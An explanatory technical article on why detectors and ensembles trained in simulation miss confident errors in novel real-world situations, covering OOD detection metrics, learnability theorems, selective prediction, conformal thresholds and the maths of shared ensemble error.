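# Confidently wrong in new situations: the shared blind spots of learned uncertainty estimators

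## Simulator-trained agents and errors made with high confidence

In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses a series of actions, such as how far to turn a car's wheel and when to brake. Developers often train agents in simulators, where practice is inexpensive and a crash hurts nobody. No simulator matches the real world completely, and where the two differ, the agent can confidently choose a wrong action. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator that covers turning and stopping but contains no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, an agent trained in this simulator keeps driving beside an ambulance when it should pull over. The agent's internal description of the scene is the same with or without the ambulance, so its confidence is also the same.

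A common safeguard is a detector, which scores each situation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detector usually learns from the same simulated data as the agent. If those data included no ambulances, the detector may have no more information about them than the agent had.

Driverless cars already in use have failed in outwardly similar ways. Shepardson (2026), in *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*, reported on a letter in which the head of the US vehicle safety regulator described driverless cars that blocked ambulances and did not respond to flashing lights or flares. Commercial fleets also learn from real driving, so these incidents are not by themselves evidence of a gap in a simulator.

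### Training in a simulator or a world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Over many rounds, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) defines the sim-to-real problem as the failure of a policy learned in the simulator to carry over to the real environment.

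*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) divides this gap into an observation gap and a dynamics gap for a driving policy trained entirely in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The observation gap arises because CARLA supplies a complete bird's-eye-view grid of the surroundings, 192 by 192 cells in 14 layers, while a real car's sensors provide less complete and less orderly data. The dynamics gap arises because a real car's wheelbase, steering ratio, response delay and tyre grip differ from the simulated ones, so the same steering command moves it differently.

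The simulator also has to react to the agent. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, where the other cars move but don't respond to the agent. In a closed-loop simulation, they brake or swerve in response to what the agent does. Reinforcement learning needs this because the agent learns from the consequences of its actions.

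Some developers now replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to generate camera and laser-scanner data for events that its cars had never recorded, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Engineers can request scenes in ordinary language. This reduces the number of situations missing from training, but someone still has to think to request a scene with an ambulance, for example, or the model has to produce one unprompted. A learned simulator also adds prediction errors.

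### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and uncertainty

Most models attach a confidence to each output, typically the probability they assign to their top answer. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, sort errors by this number. Known unknowns are errors made with low confidence, and unknown unknowns are errors made with high confidence. In their example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may come to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat, with high confidence. Low confidence can prompt a call for help, but the classifier is confident about this dog and about other white dogs too, because such errors tend to cluster. A blind spot is a region of situations in which a model makes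 errors that its own confidence does not reveal.

The white dog is also out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Being OOD is not the same as being misclassified. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shifts that leave the right label unchanged, such as a cartoon of a cat in place of a photograph, from shifts that bring in a new class, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". The classifier may label the cartoon correctly, but it has no correct label for the aeroplane, and it may still answer confidently if the aeroplane happens to share some feature that separates cats from dogs. Safety engineers mostly want to know about errors, but researchers mostly grade detectors on whether they flag novelty, which is only indirect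 evidence about errors.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, such as a fair coin toss. The distinction is less firm than the names suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can shrink uncertainty that looked irreducible.

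More data does not always reduce uncertainty, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small construction. Every training example comes from place A, where the labels are fair coin flips. At place B, the label equals a hidden bit that influences nothing at A. A million more examples from A would leave one full bit of uncertainty about the label at B, but a single observation at B would remove it. If A is the simulator and B is the street, longer training in the simulator does not reduce this particular uncertainty. The ambulance case is worse in one respect. An ideal reasoner in Young's construction would at least report the missing bit, whereas the driving agent's training contains no sign that anything is missing, because pulling over for an ambulance was never the right action there.

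### Ensembles and thresholds

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in practice is an ensemble, several models trained separately on the same task. They usually differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the data, though some designs also give each member its own resampled copy of the data. Where training examples are plentiful, the data pull all the members to the same answer. Where examples are thin, the members are freer to drift apart. Their disagreement on an input *x* is the spread of their predictions:

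$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(x) - \bar f(x) \rVert^2$$

Here *M* is the number of members, *f<sub>m</sub>(x)* is the prediction of member *m*, and *f̄(x)* is their average. Suppose three members predict that a car will be moving at 10, 12 and 14 metres per second. The average is 12 and the disagreement is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. If all three predict 12, the disagreement is zero even if the car's true speed is 5, because the formula does not include the correct answer. Disagreement cannot measure a shared error, one that every member makes, because it shifts each prediction and the average by the same amount and cancels out.

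Any score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) follow a typical procedure in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors on reinforcement learning agents. They ran a trained agent in an undisturbed simulator, a moon-landing game, and fitted each detector on thirty clean runs. For most detectors, they set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on clean data. At the 99th percentile, for instance, about one clean step in a hundred raises a false alarm.

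A threshold chosen this way fixes the false-alarm rate on data that resemble the simulator, but not the miss rate, which depends on novel cases that nobody has collected. Developers could tune the threshold on examples of novel data. However, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) against tuning on the same novel data later used for testing, because nobody can assume they know what unseen novel cases will look like.

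### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, one of the two measures most often used to report results, is the chance that a detector scores a random novel case above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If four familiar cases score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four novel cases score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, there are 16 pairs of one novel and one familiar case. The novel case scores higher in 14 of them, all except 0.4 and 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Ties count as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies.

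FPR95 is a detector's error rate on one class when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other class right, and authors disagree about which class should set the threshold. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues require the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then count false alarms on clean data. With only four cases, 95% means all four, so the threshold has to sit at 0.4. One familiar case (the 0.6) then sets off an alarm, and FPR95 is 25%. *EulerLoRA* (2026) does the opposite, accepting at least 95% of the familiar cases and then counting the novel ones that slip through. The threshold then has to sit just above 0.6, the novel cases at 0.4 and 0.5 pass unnoticed, and FPR95 is 50%. Because the same scores can produce a figure twice as large under the second convention, an FPR95 reported without its convention is close to useless.

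A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a published detector, ODIN, on a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.899, but with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector missed 51% of the house numbers. For agents, the alarm can also come late. PEDM, a detector in OOD-RL-Bench, had an AUROC of 0.927 on a fault that exaggerated the lander's movements. Its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out clean data, and on average its alarm came 297 steps after the fault began, with only 334 steps left in the run.

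The choice of familiar cases also affects the results. Scores often drift upward during a run even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can look good just because it scores late steps higher than early ones. When Mittag and colleagues compared each disturbed step with an undisturbed step at the same point in the run, one detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

### Three kinds of novelty

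Some novel inputs look unlike the model's training data, such as when a sensor starts producing noise or its readings move to a range that never occurred in training. Detectors tend to do well on these inputs. In OOD-RL-Bench, a detector that estimates how densely the training data cover each region reached an AUROC of 0.997 when the lander's readings jumped to a new range.

Other novel inputs look ordinary because the model lacks the feature that distinguishes them. The ambulance is one example. Another comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had no reason to learn what separates dogs from cats, and a detector that measured distance in its learned features scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In the extreme case, called aliasing, different real situations appear as the same state, so a detector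 that works from that state cannot tell them apart.

Whether an input looks ordinary therefore depends on the model's representation as much as on the object. An ambulance has distinctive colours and lights in a raw camera image. *Sim2Real-AD* narrows the gap between real and simulated observations by converting real ones into the simulator's grid format before the policy receives them. If none of the grid's layers marks emergency vehicles, the conversion would also turn the ambulance into another vehicle-shaped patch, and a detector placed after the conversion would receive only that patch.

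An input can also look familiar when its consequences have changed. A road may look the same, but if the tyres grip less, the usual braking distance is too short. In one OOD-RL-Bench test, the lander moved differently only on steps when its main engine fired, and the best of eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.636. In another, the recorded sensor readings arrived up to ten steps late. Each late reading was one the lander normally produces, so detectors that judged readings one at a time had no abnormal value to detect. The best AUROC, 0.697, came from PEDM, which compares each reading with a prediction.

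### Four kinds of detector

Differences in the information detectors use matter more here than differences in their mathematics. Input-only detectors score the current situation by itself, using measures such as the model's own confidence, the distance from the training data, or ensemble disagreement. Ensemble disagreement counts as input-only even when the ensemble predicts the next state, because the formula never uses the next state that actually occurs. The advantage of input-only detectors is that they can raise an alarm before the agent acts.

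Outcome-checking detectors wait one step and compare what happened with what a learned model predicted. One of them, PEDM, draws many predictions of the next state from an ensemble and uses the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest prediction as its score. It is best suited to detecting changes in the consequences of actions. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) notes that detectors of this type can miss when an agent enters unfamiliar situations if every step remains predictable. The ambulance may be such a case, because the car that fails to pull over can keep moving just as its model predicts while harming the patient in the ambulance.

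Batch detectors pool many unlabelled real inputs and compare them with the training data as a group. A shift in the average of a thousand readings is much less likely to be chance than one odd reading. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this approach, using only the mean over a whole episode and a measure of the episode's similarity to a summary of the training data. Pooling could in principle reveal an ambulance indirectly, if the surrounding cars pull over far more often than they did in the simulator, but it would not show which action was wrong.

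Oracle-based detectors get correct labels from a source outside the model, called an oracle, such as a human expert or a physical test. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that detecting unknown unknowns requires an oracle, because the model's confidence doesn't indicate where they are. They treat the oracle's time as limited, so they choose carefully which cases it labels.

Working systems combine these sources with hand-written knowledge. Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A traffic rule that an engineer wrote did not come from simulated driving, so that layer's success would be little evidence of what a detector trained only in simulation can do.

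If everything a detector has learned, including its threshold, came from simulation, which of the three cases can it catch: inputs that look unusual, inputs that look ordinary because a feature is missing, or familiar inputs with changed consequences? Input-only and outcome-checking detectors have only that simulated knowledge and whatever the agent encounters on the road. Batch and oracle-based detectors use additional information from the real world, so it also matters how much of it they need before they can raise an alarm.

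## What can be proved about detecting novelty from training data

### Two real situations behind one simulator state

A short proof settles the case of aliasing. Let φ be the map that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use to turn each real state into a simulator state. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be a road with an ambulance coming up behind the car and *r*<sub>2</sub> the same road without it, and suppose that φ sends both to the simulator state *z*. A detector that receives only simulator states computes some score *g*(*z*), so the two roads get the same score and every threshold treats them alike. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm still depends only on *z*. Among all encounters that appear as *z*,

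$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{ambulance}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no ambulance})$$

The left side is the detector's hit rate and the right side is its false-alarm rate.

Suppose 1,000 encounters appear as *z* and 10 of them involve an ambulance. A detector that never raises an alarm misses all 10. One that always raises an alarm catches all 10 but also interrupts 990 ordinary drives. One that raises an alarm at random a fifth of the time catches 2 on average and adds 198 false alarms. About 1% of alarms concern an ambulance whatever the alarm rate, because 1% of the encounters do. The AUROC is 0.5 because every ambulance encounter gets the same score as every ordinary one. More simulated driving or a larger ensemble would change *g* but not φ.

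Even outside information about *z* doesn't distinguish the real states that correspond to it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count a simulator state as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the corresponding real states. An engineer who learned that *z* was a blind spot could make the car ask for help there every time, but this would produce 990 needless alarms along with the 10 useful ones.

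The proof requires the two situations to match in everything the detector receives. If the detector also keeps a record of earlier states, and other cars pull over before the ambulance arrives, the records differ and the proof no longer applies. Real cases may also match only partly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent has, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Suppose that 8 of the 10 ambulances register as large vehicles, but only 99 of the other 990 encounters involve one. An alarm for large vehicles would then have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. However, driving past large vehicles was always correct in the simulator, so nothing in the simulated data favours this rule.

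### What familiar examples reveal about novel ones

Where the detector's input does differ, a learner still has to find the difference without any novel examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when this is possible. They call a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel, a domain. If the detector only has to separate the two, its risk on a domain is

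$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{novel}}$$

Here α is the share of novel inputs during use, *R*<sub>familiar</sub> is the false-alarm rate, and *R*<sub>novel</sub> is the miss rate. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if a single algorithm, trained on *n* familiar examples, comes within a margin ε(*n*) of the best available rule on every domain in the set, and ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Covering every domain is demanding because the algorithm must handle any novel distribution in the set without having sampled it.

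Detecting novelty from training data is impossible when familiar and novel inputs overlap. For example, a sensor's familiar readings might fall evenly between 0 and 10, and its novel readings evenly between 8 and 18. If 1% of readings are novel, accepting everything from 8 to 10 as familiar causes errors on 0.2% of all readings, while flagging that range causes errors on 19.8%. If 99% are novel, the two figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the right rule for both. Fang and colleagues prove that novelty detection is not learnable over the set of all domains, unless every available rule separates familiar from novel inputs in the same way.

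Fang and colleagues' next theorem covers the case where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in all four ways but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible, but the theorem shows that it doesn't for novelty detection under two mild conditions: for each input, at least one rule flags it as novel, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

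*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers an easier task for the learner, in which the algorithm can use any rule and draw as many samples as the particular domain requires. Detection is still unlearnable when the only assumption is that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. For example, familiar readings might fill the line from 0 to 1 except for one tiny gap that contains all the novel readings. A thousand training readings leave about a thousand spaces between neighbours, and any of them could contain the real gap. Flagging all of these spaces would raise false alarms almost everywhere, while flagging none would miss every novel reading.

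Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) on every such domain. If 1% of inputs are novel, this bound is 0.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 1%, so in the worst case training barely lowers the risk.

Further assumptions make detection learnable again. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for domains without overlap. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

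| Additional assumption | Algorithm may draw as many samples as the domain needs | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Known minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
| Known limit on how sharply the density of familiar or novel inputs can change | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
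| Convex familiar region, in two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Convex familiar region, with familiar inputs that have a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

If novel inputs are known to lie at least a distance τ from all familiar ones, a simple algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. This matches the success of detectors on sensor readings that jump to a new range. Knowing only that the familiar region is convex is not enough, because the familiar inputs may lie almost entirely on the rim of a disc. Joining any finite number of training examples on the rim gives a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so new familiar inputs on the rim fall outside it and cause false alarms.

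Fang and colleagues also found that when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, novelty detection using rules built from standard neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, a detector with enough samples can list nearly all the familiar inputs and flag anything else.

The minimum distance depends on novel inputs as well as familiar ones, so simulated data can't establish it. Someone has to know that ambulances lie at least τ away from every simulated scene in the detector's representation. The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, so they don't predict that a particular detector will miss a particular ambulance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, which is plausible for images that differ plainly in content and style. A developer who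 relies on such a property still needs evidence for it from outside the simulator.

### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

An agent can sometimes identify inputs on which its answer must be right without judging whether they are novel. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) proposed a rule for this, the unanimity principle, in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. The agent considers every hypothesis in a chosen class that fits the training data. If they all give the same output on a new input, the agent returns that output, and otherwise it answers "don't know". If the class contains the true hypothesis, that hypothesis fits the data and is among those that agree, so the shared answer is correct. This holds for any distribution of new inputs, even if an adversary picks them.

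Suppose a robot gripper can hold a cup if its force lies within some unknown interval. A weaker grip drops the cup and a stronger one crushes it. In training, forces of 4 and 6 newtons held the cup, 1 newton dropped it and 9 newtons crushed it. Every interval that fits these results starts between 1 and 4 newtons and ends between 6 and 9. All of them include 5 newtons and exclude 10, so it is certain that 5 newtons will hold the cup and 10 will not. Only some of them include 7.5 newtons, so the right response for that force is "don't know".

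If we train an ensemble of five learners that each pick the tightest interval that fits the data, all five return the interval from 4 to 6. They all predict failure at 7.5 newtons, so their disagreement there is zero, but the interval from 2 to 8 fits the data equally well. If that is the true interval, all five are wrong. Five learners that always pick the widest interval would also agree completely, but they would predict success at 8.5 newtons, which would crush the cup. Giving each learner its own resampled data doesn't solve the problem. A tightest-interval learner whose sample lacked the 6-newton example would stop at 4, so the learners would disagree at 5 newtons, where the full data determine the answer. They would still all predict failure at 7.5 newtons.

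The preference for tight intervals is an inductive bias, so repeated runs of one learner sample the hypotheses that bias favors instead of the full range. In this example, comparing the tightest interval with the widest would reveal every case the training data leave undecided. Khani and colleagues proved a similar result for a class of linear mappings. Comparing two suitably random members of the set consistent with the training data shows, with probability 1, whether the whole set agrees. The result depends on drawing the second mapping at random from that set. Whether random starting weights have a comparable effect for a neural network depends on how such networks extrapolate.

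Khani and colleagues tested the principle on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions to be translated into database queries. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", their method can work out the translation of "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting the known examples. Every answer it gave was correct, although the data violated some of the method's assumptions. It recovered 59% of the full queries and, to avoid errors, gave no answer for the rest.

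If the truth lies outside the hypothesis class, the hypotheses consistent with the training data can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the gripper vibrates at forces close to 5 newtons and drops the cup. The workable forces then form two separate ranges, which no single interval can describe, and every consistent interval wrongly includes 5 newtons. A larger class that allowed such gaps would avoid this error, but the system would answer "don't know" more often. If the class contained every possible function, some consistent hypothesis would contradict any answer on an unseen input, so the system would never answer there. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming that the truth lies in a restricted class, which the training data cannot confirm.

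The truth can also fall outside the class because the simulator's physics is wrong. If real cups are wetter than simulated ones, a cup may slip at a grip force of 4 newtons, even though that force held it in every simulated trial. All the hypotheses fit the simulated results, so they all wrongly predict that 4 newtons will hold the cup.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) applies a similar idea to classifiers with a learned representation. It splits the classifier into a part that converts the input into a list of numbers and a part that assigns a label to that list, and certifies agreement among the possible second parts. The certificates hold only for the current representation. If the first part gives an ambulance and a van the same numbers, every possible second part gives them the same label.

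### Adding unlabelled real examples

In the gripper example, the learner could save effort if it had a list of the forces that come up in real use, because it would have to consider 7.5 newtons only if such forces were on the list. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a guarantee. Its method takes labelled examples from a training distribution *P* and unlabelled examples from a test distribution *Q*, which may differ from *P* in any way.

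Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier *h*. It then searches the same class for a rival that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples, and it rejects every input on which the two differ. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees with *h* on more than a small fraction of the remaining test examples. If *h* is the tightest interval and many real forces lie between 7 and 8 newtons, the interval from 4 to 8.5 is such a rival, and Rejectron rejects those forces.

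With *n* examples of each kind and a class of VC dimension *d*, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{err}_Q \le 2\epsilon^*, \qquad \text{rej}_P \le \epsilon^*, \qquad \epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

The first quantity is the share of all test inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and the second is the share of new training-type inputs that it rejects. For intervals (*d* = 2) with 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, ε* is about 4.5%, so accepted errors make up at most about 9% of test inputs. With 1,000 examples of each kind, ε* is about 41% and the guarantee is practically useless. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no method can reduce errors plus rejections below a constant times √(*d*/*n*), so even a better algorithm would need large samples for those classes.

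The share of test data that Rejectron rejects can reach ε* plus the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If 30% of real inputs are of a kind that never occurs in the simulator and the rest match it, the bound allows Rejectron to reject about 34.5% of real inputs. If every real input is new, it may reject them all.

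Unlabelled test examples help because a confident error can be impossible to detect when each input is examined alone. An adversary who finds a single image that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times, and the repetition is suspicious even though each copy looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a system on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A simple version of their method kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals.

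The method assumes that the right label is a fixed function of the input, that this function belongs to the chosen class, and that it is the same in training and in use. Aliasing breaks the first assumption, because the right action at *z* depends on an ambulance that *z* does not record. A change in tyre grip can break the third. The guarantee also weakens if the class contains only an approximately correct rule. If the best rule has an error rate η on both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is on the order of 10% when η is 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a newer algorithm for the same problem, but its error bound still includes the test error of a reference rule from the class, which more data can't reduce.

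These results concern separate inputs, but an agent's actions affect which inputs come next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to an agent that imitates an expert. The agent trains on recordings of the expert's states and actions in one environment, and of only the expert's states in a second environment. For driving, the recordings from the second environment could be dashcam footage without the steering commands. The agent follows one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions, compares it at each step with a small set of other policies that also fit, and stops at the first disagreement.

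A symmetry argument shows that a small set of comparison policies is enough. If 19 comparison policies and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over the policies that fit, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to depart from the agent's policy on any given recording. The probability that the challenger departs before all 19 others is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the drive. Goel and colleagues build on this to prove that the agent rarely stops in the training environment and that, until it stops in the new environment, it performs nearly as well there as the expert.

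The basic result assumes that the expert acts the same way in a given state in both environments. Because a human driver brakes earlier on ice, for example, the state would have to include whether the road is icy. Goel and colleagues also consider experts who act differently in the two environments, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows. In all versions, the guarantee covers only what happens up to the moment of stopping, so a car that halts in a fast lane would satisfy it regardless of what happened next.

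### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that can ask for help needs a reason to expect trouble before any has occurred. The idealised agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gets this reason from its starting assumptions. It weights possible world models by their initial plausibility and by how well they have predicted events so far. At every step it takes the most heavily weighted models until they cover a chosen fraction β of the total weight, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to a mentor, such as a human, if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

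The main safety theorem concerns an event *E* that has never happened, such as a particular kind of crash. The list of models includes a variant of the true world that is identical until *E* occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Experience without *E* can't count against this variant relative to the truth, because both make the same predictions. As long as the variant stays within the fraction β, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers. If the variant starts with weight *v*, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

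$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{v}$$

Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent in advance, but the required caution can be extreme. If *v* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999999%.

An ensemble trained in a simulator has no member that corresponds to the disaster variant. All its members learn from data without *E*, and ordinary training does not favour a model that predicts ruin from an event that never occurred. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers the possibility of ruin because its designers included such models in its list.

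Cohen and Hutter's theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that a program of limited complexity can recognise *E* from the agent's record of observations and actions. Blocking an ambulance does not count as such an event if it leaves no trace in the observations, so aliasing can make the pessimistic agent fail too. The theorem covers only the agent's own actions, so preventing *E* altogether also requires a mentor who will not cause it. They show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models.

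In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list of world models with a measure of similarity. In their setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The authors first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

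The positive result adds a limit on the complexity of the mentor's possible policies, under which the agent's additional risk and its rate of asking both approach zero. Both results assume local generalisation, which means that if the agent in situation *x* copies what the mentor did in situation *x′*, the loss in safety is at most a constant times the distance between *x* and *x′*. The agent can then act alone near situations that the mentor has already handled, and ask when it is far from all of them. Two aliased situations are at distance zero in the agent's representation, so the assumption would require the mentor's action on the empty road to be just as safe with an ambulance behind, which is false.

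*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also pursue reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent approaches the mentor's performance and asks for help less and less often, without prior knowledge or resets. The guaranteed improvement is very slow when situations have many dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the bound on total lost reward grows with running time *T* roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). For *n* = 10, halving the bound on average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps. A driving scene has far more than 10 dimensions unless someone finds a compact description that keeps similar situations together.

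*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. Its agent starts with a policy that works on familiar inputs and abstains when an input is so unfamiliar that an error might be catastrophic. The approach again depends on distance from familiar inputs, and the agent needs a safe way to abstain, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

### Why a conformal threshold calibrated in simulation gives no assurance on the road

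Conformal prediction sets thresholds without any of these assumptions about hypothesis classes or mentors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains how it works for outlier detection. Suppose an engineer runs any detector, good or bad, on 999 fresh simulated scenes and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest score. If a new scene comes from the same simulator, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

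The argument requires only that the new scene be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, which holds only if it comes from the same distribution as the other 999. On a real road, camera noise could push every score above the threshold and set off constant alarms, or every scene could score low and the detector would stay silent. Neither outcome would contradict the guarantee, because it doesn't apply to real scenes. Even inside the simulator, the guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate, as with any percentile threshold. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee and catch 1% of novel scenes.

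Conformal methods can also give a set of possible answers for each input, with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 99% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates give a theorem for data that drift away from the calibration data. If every calibration example has equal weight and lies at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the real data, the guaranteed rate falls from 99% to about 79%. At a distance of 0.5, it falls to about zero. To calculate the guaranteed rate, the engineer has to know this distance, which can't be determined from simulated data alone.

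Reweighting the calibration examples restores the guarantee if the engineer knows exactly how the mix of inputs has changed, and if the right answer for each input has stayed the same. For example, if a simulator shows too few rainy scenes, the engineer can give each one more weight. Reweighting can't help with ambulances if the calibration set contains none.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a system in which a robot asks for help when its conformal set contains too many plausible plans. This works when the robot's scores reflect its uncertainty. If the planner is confident in one wrong plan, the set may contain only that plan, and the robot won't ask for help.

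Calibrating on real data would restore the guarantee, but only as an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that every error may fall within one group. If 10 of 1,000 real encounters involve an ambulance, a 95% guarantee allows about 50 errors, and all 10 ambulances could be among them. The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this requires the group to be part of the input, so it can't be used in a car whose state doesn't record ambulances.

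## Mathematical reasons why ensemble members make the same error

The five interval learners in the gripper example all gave the same answer, although their data did not determine it. Neural networks with different random starting weights vary more in their predictions, so their disagreement provides some information about their errors. The amount depends on how much of the error all members share and how much is specific to each member.

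### Shared and individual error

Suppose an ensemble of *J* models predicts a number, such as a car's speed one second from now. Write the error of member *j*, its prediction minus the truth, as

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

Here *c* is the shared part and *u<sub>j</sub>* is the individual part. Both vary from one situation to the next. We assume that both average zero, and that the individual parts all have the same variance and are independent of each other and of *c*.

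Averaging the members' predictions leaves *c* untouched and shrinks only the individual parts, because the average of *J* independent quantities has 1/*J* of the variance of one:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Because the shared part cancels out of disagreement, each member's deviation from the average prediction is *u<sub>j</sub>* minus the average of the individual parts. The expected square of this difference is Var(*u*) − Var(*u*)/*J*, so the expected disagreement is

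$$E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both formulas for panels of language models that grade written responses. They also define an effective size, the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. The table compares two ensembles of five members, where each member's error has a variance of 1.

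| | Mostly shared errors | Only individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Var(*c*) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Var(*u*) | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of the mean error | 0.848 | 0.2 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.152 | 0.8 |
| Effective size | 1.2 | 5 |

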